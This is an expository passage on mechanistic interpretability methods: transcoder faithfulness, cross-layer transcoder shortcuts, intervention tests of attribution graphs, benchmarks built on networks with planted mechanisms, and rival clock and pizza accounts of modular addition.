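Jacobian matching adds the squared differences between the two tables to the training penalty. Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing the whole table would be extremely expensive for a real layer, but random directions v give the same value on average:

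‖J_network − J_transcoder‖² = E_v[K ‖J_network v − J_transcoder v‖²]

If v picks one of the three inputs at random, each multiplication returns one column of the table. The columns differ by 2 in squared length, so multiplying by K = 3 gives an estimate of 6. When Olah added this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the three repeated inputs remained slightly distorted.

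A transcoder could satisfy the penalty without having the right mechanism by using features with large weights and strongly negative biases. These features have steep slopes but are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. A sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active features reduces the advantage of using them.

Olah also thinks that a good transcoder should not match the Jacobian perfectly. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so each feature is spread over several neurons that also help represent other features. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, he expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that feature and nine small ones for other features. A readable substitute should ignore the small ones, so nobody knows what score a perfectly faithful transcoder would get. The comparison also covers only inputs near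 those someone has tried.

### A substitute that skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder has more room to differ from the network, because a feature at an early layer can write a later layer's output directly. Georg Lange and colleagues demonstrate this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), with a network whose weights they set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 (true) or −1 (false), and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer has four neurons:

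e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It is 1 only if both pairs differ.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs to a network that calculates its answer in two steps. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight features at the first layer and none at the second. Four of these features each activated on one of the four inputs whose answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final result. The other four detected pairs that were equal. The transcoder had replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table. Transcoders trained separately for each layer recovered the two steps.

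An intervention distinguishes the network from the cross-layer substitute's lookup table. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1, so i is 1. If an experimenter sets e to 0 before the second layer uses it, i falls to 0 in the network. In the substitute, i stays at 1 because it does not depend on e. Lange and colleagues confirmed that cutting the connection between the layers breaks the network.

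The training penalty rewards the shortcut. For a feature with activation a_i, Ameisen and colleagues' penalty is

λ tanh(c ‖W_dec,i‖ a_i)

where ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of everything the feature writes, joined into one long vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a total length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features would have lengths adding up to 4. The tanh levels off at high values, which makes the single feature cheaper still. Some other transcoders only limit how many features are active, so writing to more layers costs them nothing.

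Lange and colleagues agree that a shallow calculation usually needs many more features than a deep one. But inactive features add nothing to the penalty, so a long lookup table incurs little penalty as long as few of its entries are active at once. They concede that their network has only 16 inputs and that lookup tables may be unworkable for the far more varied inputs of a language model.

They suggest penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, which would raise the total penalty in the example from 2 to 4. A reader who tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. Letting each feature write only to the next few layers might also help, but a feature could still skip steps within that range.

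Any such fix could undermine the advantage cross-layer transcoders were meant to have, because a feature that really persists through ten layers looks just like a shortcut past nine of them. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed this ambiguity in the Copenhagen example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that the graph is unfaithful if the original model works that way.

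### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Lange and colleagues also trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, cross-layer graphs attributed nearly all the output to features in the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs the contributions grew steadily with depth.

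Skipped steps would produce both patterns, but so would the legitimate merging of repeated features, which also moves activity to the earliest layer where a feature appears. The patterns are therefore only weak evidence of skipped steps.

Gemma has memorised the MIT licence, a standard text that comes with a lot of free software. In one example, it completes the licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph combines features for words about selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features also responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and to none of 20 controls, so they are not specific to the licence. Steering the model against them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

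The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent of these verb features. Its graph ran mostly from the first two layers to the output, which suggests that the model looks up the memorised text. Lange and colleagues admit that this account could be correct and that the intermediate features may be artefacts of the per-layer transcoder. The steering result is evidence against this, because the features affect the answer on the licence itself. However, steering can also push a model into states it never enters on ordinary text.

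### Is faithfulness more than correct prediction?

When Lange and colleagues presented these results online, a reader suggested testing the toy substitute on inputs other than 1 and −1. The reader thought unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour out of distribution. Lange and colleagues agreed that a faithful substitute should do well on new inputs, but replied that doing well on them isn't enough to make it faithful. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every new input even though their circuits differ.

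Another reader asked whether the circuit matters if a one-layer substitute can give the right answer on every input. Lange and colleagues answered that a transcoder is meant to show how the original solved the task, and the original took two steps.

Lange and colleagues are right about the definition, and the steps also matter to anyone who wants to change the network, as the intervention on e illustrates. But the first reader's proposal is still a good test, and the toy experiment did not include it. The two standards differ less in practice than in principle, because nobody can try every new input. Confidence about untried inputs therefore has to rest partly on evidence about the steps.

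### How closely transcoders follow real networks

Ameisen and colleagues measured mechanistic faithfulness by perturbing a local replacement model and the original model in the same way and comparing the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the changes. The tests froze attention patterns in both models, which removed one possible source of disagreement. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar scores, so these tests do not show that they are more faithful overall, whatever their advantage in the hand-built network.

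Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared Jacobians instead. They also used cosine similarity, treating each table as one long list of numbers. The memorising substitute above would score 3/(√3 × 3), or about 0.58, at p. For a transcoder at a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, they found a similarity of about 0.3 with the layer it replaces. (Scores for tables of such different sizes are not directly comparable.)

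Nearly all of that similarity came from features that copy a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these "neuron features" and identify them by weights that closely match one neuron's. Neuron features alone reached the same 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. At a late layer of the model, neuron features made up about 9% of the features in this kind of transcoder but 64% of its feature activations.

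The other features were also less reproducible. In most set-ups, when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, most of the features that appeared in both were neuron features. In one type of transcoder, many of the other features had barely moved from their starting weights. In a second type, most active features moved, so the lack of movement may depend on the training method.

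These results suggest that many transcoder features help to reproduce a layer's output without corresponding to anything stable in the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from the most active neurons alone. After some training to correct the output, these models matched the original model's predictions more closely than models built from transcoders did, even though the transcoders reproduced each layer's output better. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the neurons, because their correction was trained partly to match the final predictions.

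A low Jacobian score does not prove that a feature is spurious. For a prompt about translating the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three neurons that also respond to other things, and transcoder features combined a few neurons into a cleaner signal for the colour. Jacobians also describe only the effects of tiny changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how faithful transcoders are under larger interventions. In the only two cross-layer transcoders they examined, features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble single neurons less. This preliminary result fits Lange and colleagues' concern.

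### Interventions on the original model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse studied in place of a human. Conclusions about the substitute apply to the original only if the two are relevantly similar, and researchers often assume this similarity without testing it. Šekrst and Geld say that a transcoder counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's, even though its parts may not correspond to anything in the original.

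Researchers test attribution graphs on the original model to check whether the substitute computes the answer differently. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". A substitute that misrepresented the original model would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

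Šekrst and Geld accept that this reduces the problem but don't think it removes it, because the features still come from the transcoder. They describe the standard too narrowly, since Ameisen and colleagues also compare responses to perturbations. But the Dallas result, like the Eiffel Tower patch, does leave a rival explanation open, because the inserted features might already encode "Sacramento" rather than represent California.

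Some of these tests are also less demanding than they look. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of a word. If researchers suppress A while attention stays frozen, B is almost certain to fall, because the same fixed weights determine both the edge in the graph and the effect of the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only the knock-on effects on C and the word really test the graph. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first, which is good evidence that the graphs are often roughly right. When testing individual graphs, however, the researchers usually altered whole groups of features, chose the layer where the effect was largest, and often had to push features well below zero to change the output.

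An intervention's effect can recur without the proposed mechanism, as a finding about poetry shows. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the ending, but only when done at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model plans its rhymes.

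Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the same kind of intervention on four much smaller open models, using publicly available cross-layer transcoders. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention again worked at only one position, but that position was the end of the prompt, just before the word the model was about to write. Intervening at the line breaks did nothing. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two combinations.

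Adding random features also had its greatest effect at the end of the prompt, though that effect was much smaller. An intervention that works at only one position is therefore weak evidence of planning. The features that Jacopin "suppressed" were already inactive at that position, so the intervention pushed the activations in a new direction instead of removing a plan. Features pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common at line breaks than in the middle of lines.

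These prompts left the model only one word to write, so Jacopin also cut them off at a line break and let the models write a whole line. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature for "around" made "around" the first word of 703 out of 720 lines but hardly changed the rhyme at the end. A typical line was "Around the town, she went about."

Jacopin's search of the transcoder features might have missed the plan, since he looked for features that promote rhyming words and did not have attribution graphs like those of Lindsey and colleagues. He therefore ran a test that needs no transcoder. He took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word before the line break, which set the rhyme, and patched all the activations at the line break from one poem into the other. Gemma switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The difference was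 not statistically significant, and the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

This is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't store a plan for the rhyme at the line break of such poems, whatever features one uses to look for it. It isn't evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is far larger, and Jacopin calls the original mechanism "not recovered" rather than refuted. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen report that planning becomes stronger in larger models of the Qwen3 family. Patching could show, without a substitute, whether those models store the rhyme at the line break.

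## Trying the methods on networks whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows how often interpretability methods give wrong explanations of trained language models, because the right explanations aren't available for comparison. Without that error rate, it is hard to judge how strongly a positive result supports an explanation. Suppose a method gives digit-summing as the mechanism for 90 of 100 networks built to sum digits, but also for 30 of 100 networks built as lookup tables. That result is then only three times as likely for a digit-summing network as for a lookup table. Researchers can count the 30 errors only if they already know which networks are lookup tables.

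*CircuitKIT* (2026) tests six circuit-finding algorithms on GPT-2's "Mary and John" task. One found a circuit that scored a perfect 1.000 when everything outside it was set to zero, but none of its top attention heads were in the circuit that earlier researchers had published. The algorithm may have failed, or it may have found a second mechanism. The published circuit isn't a reliable answer key. In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues measured each component's effect on this task and found that some components outside the published circuit matter more than some inside it.

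### Writing a program into the weights

One way to know a network's mechanism reliably is to choose it before building the network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers. One program computes the fraction of letters that are "x" up to each position in a text. For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention layer then averages the marks up to the current position. Each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, so anyone can check where it is.

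Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and their variables never share dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program still worked after they cut the stream from 14 dimensions to 6.

The results were worse for a sorting program. The compiled network works out where each number belongs in the sorted list and records this position by activating one of several units. After compression the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. It seemed to store the position as a single number instead. The encoding changed even though training had penalised differences at every layer. The compiler's detailed description is therefore false of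 the compressed network, though it may still be true that the network computes each number's position and then moves the number there.

Compiled networks also let researchers find errors that comparing outputs would miss. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to read compiled weights and write out the original program. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. So in roughly 40% of cases it wrote a different program that gave the right answers, which a researcher comparing only outputs would have counted as correct. Some of these programs may differ only trivially from the originals.

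### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with a known algorithm and more natural weights. They started from interchange intervention training, which trains a network to match an algorithm under interchange interventions. But a network trained this way can still have units that affect its output and correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three units with the values 3x + 2, x and −x. The last two cancel, so swapping the first unit's activation always has the predicted effect. But on an input of 1, replacing only the second unit's activation with its value from a run on 4 changes the output from 5 to 8.

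Their stricter version also swaps the activations of components that have no counterpart in the algorithm, and penalises any change in the output. They used it to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the published "Mary and John" circuit. They trained the 16 main networks until every test swap, inside or outside the circuit, gave the right result.

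Even when a network's mechanism is known, which components count as part of the true circuit depends on the intervention. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the activations of components outside the circuit or replaced them with averages, the output barely changed. Setting them to zero sometimes had a large effect, and in one network, zeroing the median outside component changed the output 75% of the time. Strict training allows this because a component outside the circuit may still contribute a constant, which zeroing removes but a swap leaves unchanged. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

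Researchers can count a method's errors on these networks because their mechanisms are known. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared their method, CircuitLasso, with two versions of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. CircuitLasso wrongly included an average of 0.44 connections per network, compared with 0.54 and 0.85 for the other two. Omissions made up 72% to 81% of all errors, depending on the method.

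CircuitLasso records activations and fits a regression that predicts later components from earlier ones. It makes no interventions, so it provides evidence only of association. Its success may depend on how these networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues say that strict training makes unused components constant on the task's inputs, and a constant can't produce a misleading correlation. An ordinary network contains plenty of information that it doesn't use, so a regression could find many more false connections there.

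### A score that favours the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten InterpBench networks to test the usual score for a circuit. This score measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the whole network's when the experimenter replaces everything outside the circuit. They swapped some of each known circuit's connections for others, keeping the size the same. For each pair of circuits, they checked whether the one with the better score also matched the whole network's answers more often on new prompts.

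In one network, the known circuit agreed with the whole network on 99.89% of answers. Geng and colleagues compared this circuit with altered versions. When they replaced activations with zeros, the worse circuit got the better score in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, it agreed with the whole network 61 percentage points less often than the other circuit, on average. The worse circuit scored better much less often when the replacements were activations from other prompts.

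They repeated the test on circuits from four automatic search methods, both in the InterpBench networks and on four tasks in pretrained language models. This is how often the score favoured the worse of two circuits found by the same method:

| Replacement outside the circuit | InterpBench networks | Pretrained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Averages | 12.0% | 27.6% |
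| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

The tasks and candidate circuits differ between the columns, so the gap has several possible causes. Still, it suggests that error rates from networks with planted mechanisms can be too optimistic. "Worse" refers only to the answers, because nobody knows the true circuits of the pretrained models.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replacements, which give the circuit's components inputs they would not normally receive. For 100 persistent errors, they restored some of the outside signals to their normal values, and in 96 cases the better circuit then got the better score on new prompts too.

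### A language model with readable neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) train a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. They design its MLP layers so that the parts are easy to identify, but they do not plant an algorithm. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and for each token, only the eight with the highest activations stay on. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation.

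Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both assume that a layer's output has this form, and in this model the assumption is exactly true. Korznikov and colleagues trained one of each on the middle layer, giving both the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They then compared every true vector uᵢ with the closest learned feature rⱼ:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ)

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the sparse autoencoder 0.465, while 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24. But the sparse autoencoder reconstructed the layer's output with a normalised squared error of only 0.038, compared with 0.01 for the transcoder. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the learned features are the network's own.

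The transcoder's lead is compatible with Olah's example of one that memorised a data point, because memorising saved active features there, whereas here eight are always enough. The transcoder might have benefited from having the same form as the layer. Korznikov and colleagues checked this by varying the number of active features and the rule for choosing them, and the transcoder scored highest in every setting. With four active features instead of eight, its score fell to 0.661.

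Knowing a model's parts isn't enough to know how they work together. For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons gave "mirror" 96% of its usual probability when all the others were set to zero. Removing those three from the full model left about 90% of the word's usual probability. Other neurons must therefore be able to support the same word, and we can't tell from the model's design how much the three neurons and the others each contribute in a normal run.

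### Six algorithms for one task

The most direct way to test a method is to build networks that do the same task by different mechanisms and see whether the method can tell them apart. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does this for the task of checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of its six algorithms sort the numbers first. The other two look for duplicates, and one of them does so by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list. With three numbers, (3, 1, 2) becomes (2, 0, 1), which has no duplicates, while (1, 2, 2) becomes (0, 1, 1), which has one. Strict interchange training produced 100 networks of varied sizes for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate.

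The method estimates whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. For each network, it takes another implementation of the same algorithm and checks which has more similar activations, this implementation or the rival network. Activations count as similar if a linear map can convert one set into the other. If both networks work in the same way, the network's own counterpart should be closer about half the time, and if they work differently, nearly always. The result is a score called congruity:

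congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of trials in which each network's own counterpart was closer. Congruity is 1 when both shares are 0.5 and 0 when both are 1.

Congruity averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks and 0.43 within the sorting group, so the method separates the two broad strategies almost perfectly. However, the 100 networks for each algorithm all derive from a single compiled transformer, and may resemble one another because they compute the same intermediate values in the same order. A fairer test would include networks based on another programmer's version of the same algorithm.

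The paper also applies the method to the "Mary and John" task in trained models. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, but 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But the families also differ in training data and design, and because no known mechanism was planted in these models, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from a difference in algorithm.

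### From planted mechanisms to learned ones

Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks "a minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. Both arguments assume that planted mechanisms are easier to find than learned ones. This is often true, since each network has only one small task. But Gupta and colleagues also found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. They suspect that the small gradients are why some gradient-based methods did badly, in which case those methods might do better on an ordinary network.

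A failure is therefore strong evidence against a method only if the planted network did not cause it. The sparse autoencoder's failure meets this condition fairly well, because the method missed the true features even though its assumptions held exactly. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found a similar weakness in ordinary language models. In *MIB*, their benchmark of five models and four tasks, sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons for locating a variable, while distributed alignment search did best.

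The correct answers are unknown for most of what that benchmark measures, so its rankings need some caution. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition based on the benchmark, entries that used non-linear maps located variables substantially better. Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores from such maps on networks with random weights, so the improvement may come from the maps themselves. The competition also ranked circuits by faithfulness, the kind of score that was misleading in Geng and colleagues' tests.

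When a method passes, researchers learn that it can work and how often it errs on networks of that kind, but they can't assume the same error rate for a language model. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks' weights were distributed much like those of ordinary networks, and that a circuit-finding algorithm behaved similarly on both. But networks from the looser training procedure, which had the wrong circuits, resembled ordinary ones slightly more on the second measure, so this kind of resemblance is weak evidence that the mechanisms are alike.

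A trained network may also follow an algorithm only approximately. It might sum digits for most numbers and store separate corrections for the few where summing gives the wrong answer. A method that always returns one clean algorithm would miss these corrections but still do well on InterpBench, because its networks are trained until every swap matches the algorithm. To test for this weakness, researchers could plant an algorithm together with some exceptions and check whether a method finds both.

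Researchers could also test the methods on known mechanisms in more natural networks. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse layer, and each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 of the original neurons. The result is a messy layer whose origin is known, although the imitation is imperfect and may compute some outputs differently. Liu and Chen's hidden pathways are another option, because they add a known mechanism to a pretrained language model and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

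## Rival explanations of how networks add and multiply

Researchers who train a small network on arithmetic don't know in advance which mechanism it will learn, but they can write down several complete mechanisms and work out what each predicts. They have done this for addition on a clock face and for combining rearrangements of objects, and have begun to do it for ordinary sums in language models. In all three cases, different teams proposed different mechanisms for the same behaviour. Much of the early evidence fitted a rival mechanism equally well, so researchers made progress by testing predictions on which the mechanisms disagreed.

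### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, one adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 12, this is clock arithmetic: three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed an explanation, now known as the clock algorithm, of how a small transformer does this task. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number. It then adds the two angles using the identities

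cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

With p = 12 and k = 1, each step on the circle is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of 30 degrees, the position of the number 1. The network gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 0 and 2, and −1 for 7, which is opposite 1 on the circle.

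Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe a second algorithm, which never multiplies the coordinates. It averages the two points instead, so it works with the inside of the circle. For 10 and 3 the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which is at an angle of 15 degrees, half of the answer's 30. The midpoints for 0 + 1 and 5 + 8, which also equal 1, lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line and a pair of opposite "pizza slices" around it, so the network only has to find out which slices the midpoint is in. This takes absolute values, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, as in Olah's toy network. The score is now

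|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the score of the right answer depend on how far apart the two numbers are:

| Sum (p = 12) | Right answer's score in the clock | Right answer's score in the pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is at the centre. The same is true of 2 + 8, which has a different answer, so a single pizza can't distinguish the two sums. Networks solve this problem by using several circles with different values of k, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

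### Measurements that separate them

With enough circles, both algorithms get every sum right, so Zhong and colleagues looked for other differences. They trained two kinds of transformer with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it could only add the two numbers' vectors.

One measure, gradient symmetricity, is the similarity between a score's responses to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. In a pizza, the similarity is 1 because the network adds the vectors before doing anything else, so the responses are identical. In a clock, the response to one number depends on the position of the other. For 10 + 3 = 1, the clock formula gives a similarity of −0.87.

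Another measure, distance irrelevance, is the variation in the right answer's score among sums with the same difference a − b, divided by its variation among all sums. It should be low for the pizza algorithm, where the score depends on a − b, and higher for the clock algorithm.

| Measure | Expected in a pizza | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
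| Distance irrelevance | 0 to 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from each network. The fixed-attention network then failed completely on sums whose two inputs differed by certain amounts, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

For each main circle of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained just over 99% of the variation in the scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed like decent support for the clock formula.

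These results are strong evidence that the fixed-attention network is not a clock, but weaker evidence that the ordinary network is one. In a pure clock, gradient symmetricity should average about 0 over all sums, because positive and negative values cancel, but the ordinary network scored 0.33.

Many networks may use neither algorithm. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later study.

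### Are they one algorithm?

Two later papers argue that the clock and the pizza are not really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined groups of neurons that respond to the same circle. If the ordinary transformer added the angles before this layer, every sum should appear as a point on the rim of a circle. Instead, the sums filled a disc in both networks, as the pizza predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is plausible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice, which would make it only a how-possibly explanation.

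Their evidence against a pure clock is good, but they go too far in treating the two kinds of network as the same. Across many trained networks of each kind, the neurons' preferred inputs had nearly the same distribution, with a distance of about 0.03 on a standard scale. But the distance for gradient symmetricity was 0.775, which they call a "very strong difference" in their table. They also found that a few neurons in the ordinary networks already respond to a + b, because attention does a little of the multiplication. The ordinary transformer therefore seems to use mostly the pizza algorithm, with some of the clock algorithm.

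In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) make a more abstract claim, starting from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 + 9 = 7 on a 12-hour clock. The answer leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so it must be 3, 7 or 11, and only 7 is in both sets.

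This doesn't work for 59, which is prime. But a neuron tuned to one circle is active for a range of neighbouring answers on that circle, and which numbers are neighbours depends on the circle's value of k. Each circle therefore narrows down the answer, and several together identify it. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem and regard the clock and the pizza as two ways of implementing it.

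They had first expected networks to use the exact theorem wherever p has suitable factors, and loosened the hypothesis after finding many circles that matched no factor. In support of the looser hypothesis, they could replace the first-layer neurons with simple fitted waves without reducing accuracy, and the number of circles grew with the logarithm of p, in line with a theorem they had proved. However, their theorem assumes only that the network adds up cos(w(a + b − c)) over randomly chosen circles, which a clock also does. The growth therefore supports what the accounts have in common, and isn't evidence for the abstract account over the clock.

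As Bokulich's view of abstraction suggests, the abstract account may be how-actually even while the choice between clock and pizza is open. But it leaves some questions open that the more detailed accounts settle. For example, it doesn't predict what happens if a researcher takes the vector that enters the neurons on 0 + 1 and patches it into a run on 10 + 3. In a clock, the patched vector is identical to the one it replaces, so nothing changes. In a pizza, the answer stays the same but its score rises from 0.26 to 0.97.

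### Why training produces waves

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains, neuron by neuron, a two-layer network without attention. Each neuron's input weights follow a wave, cos(wa + φ), and its output weights follow a wave with the same frequency w and exactly twice the phase, cos(wc + 2φ). A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but the phases are spread evenly over the neurons, so most of the noise cancels, as in a majority vote.

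A short calculation shows why the phase doubles. Suppose each neuron squares its input, as in most of He and colleagues' theory (their experiments use ReLU). The square of cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) includes the term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ), which output weights with the phase 2φ can pick up. Multiplying the whole square by cos(wc + 2φ) and averaging over all phases gives

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c))

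This is the pizza formula with its first factor squared, so analysing individual neurons leads to nearly the same mechanism that Zhong and colleagues inferred from measurements of whole networks.

He and colleagues also prove that waves of different frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The winner depends on how strong each wave was in the random starting weights and how well its input and output phases were aligned. Waves can do modular addition, but that doesn't imply that training must find them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) addresses this gap in earlier work on the task by trying to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data instead of assuming them. Results like these can raise the prior odds that a certain kind of network uses a mechanism, though a particular network may still be an exception.

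### Combining rearrangements

Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of those 120. Together the rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements, a and b, and predict the combined one, ab.

Their explanation uses matrices. One can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each rearrangement so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements, which means that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them and gives each candidate c the score

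trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

As evidence, they showed that the traces from two families of matrices, one of single-entry matrices (1 or −1) and one of 4 × 4 matrices, explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. In the neurons tied to the 4 × 4 matrices, the part of the activity that matched ρ(ab) made up only 11% of the variation, but removing it raised the loss (the error that training minimises) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that depended on a or b alone had no effect.

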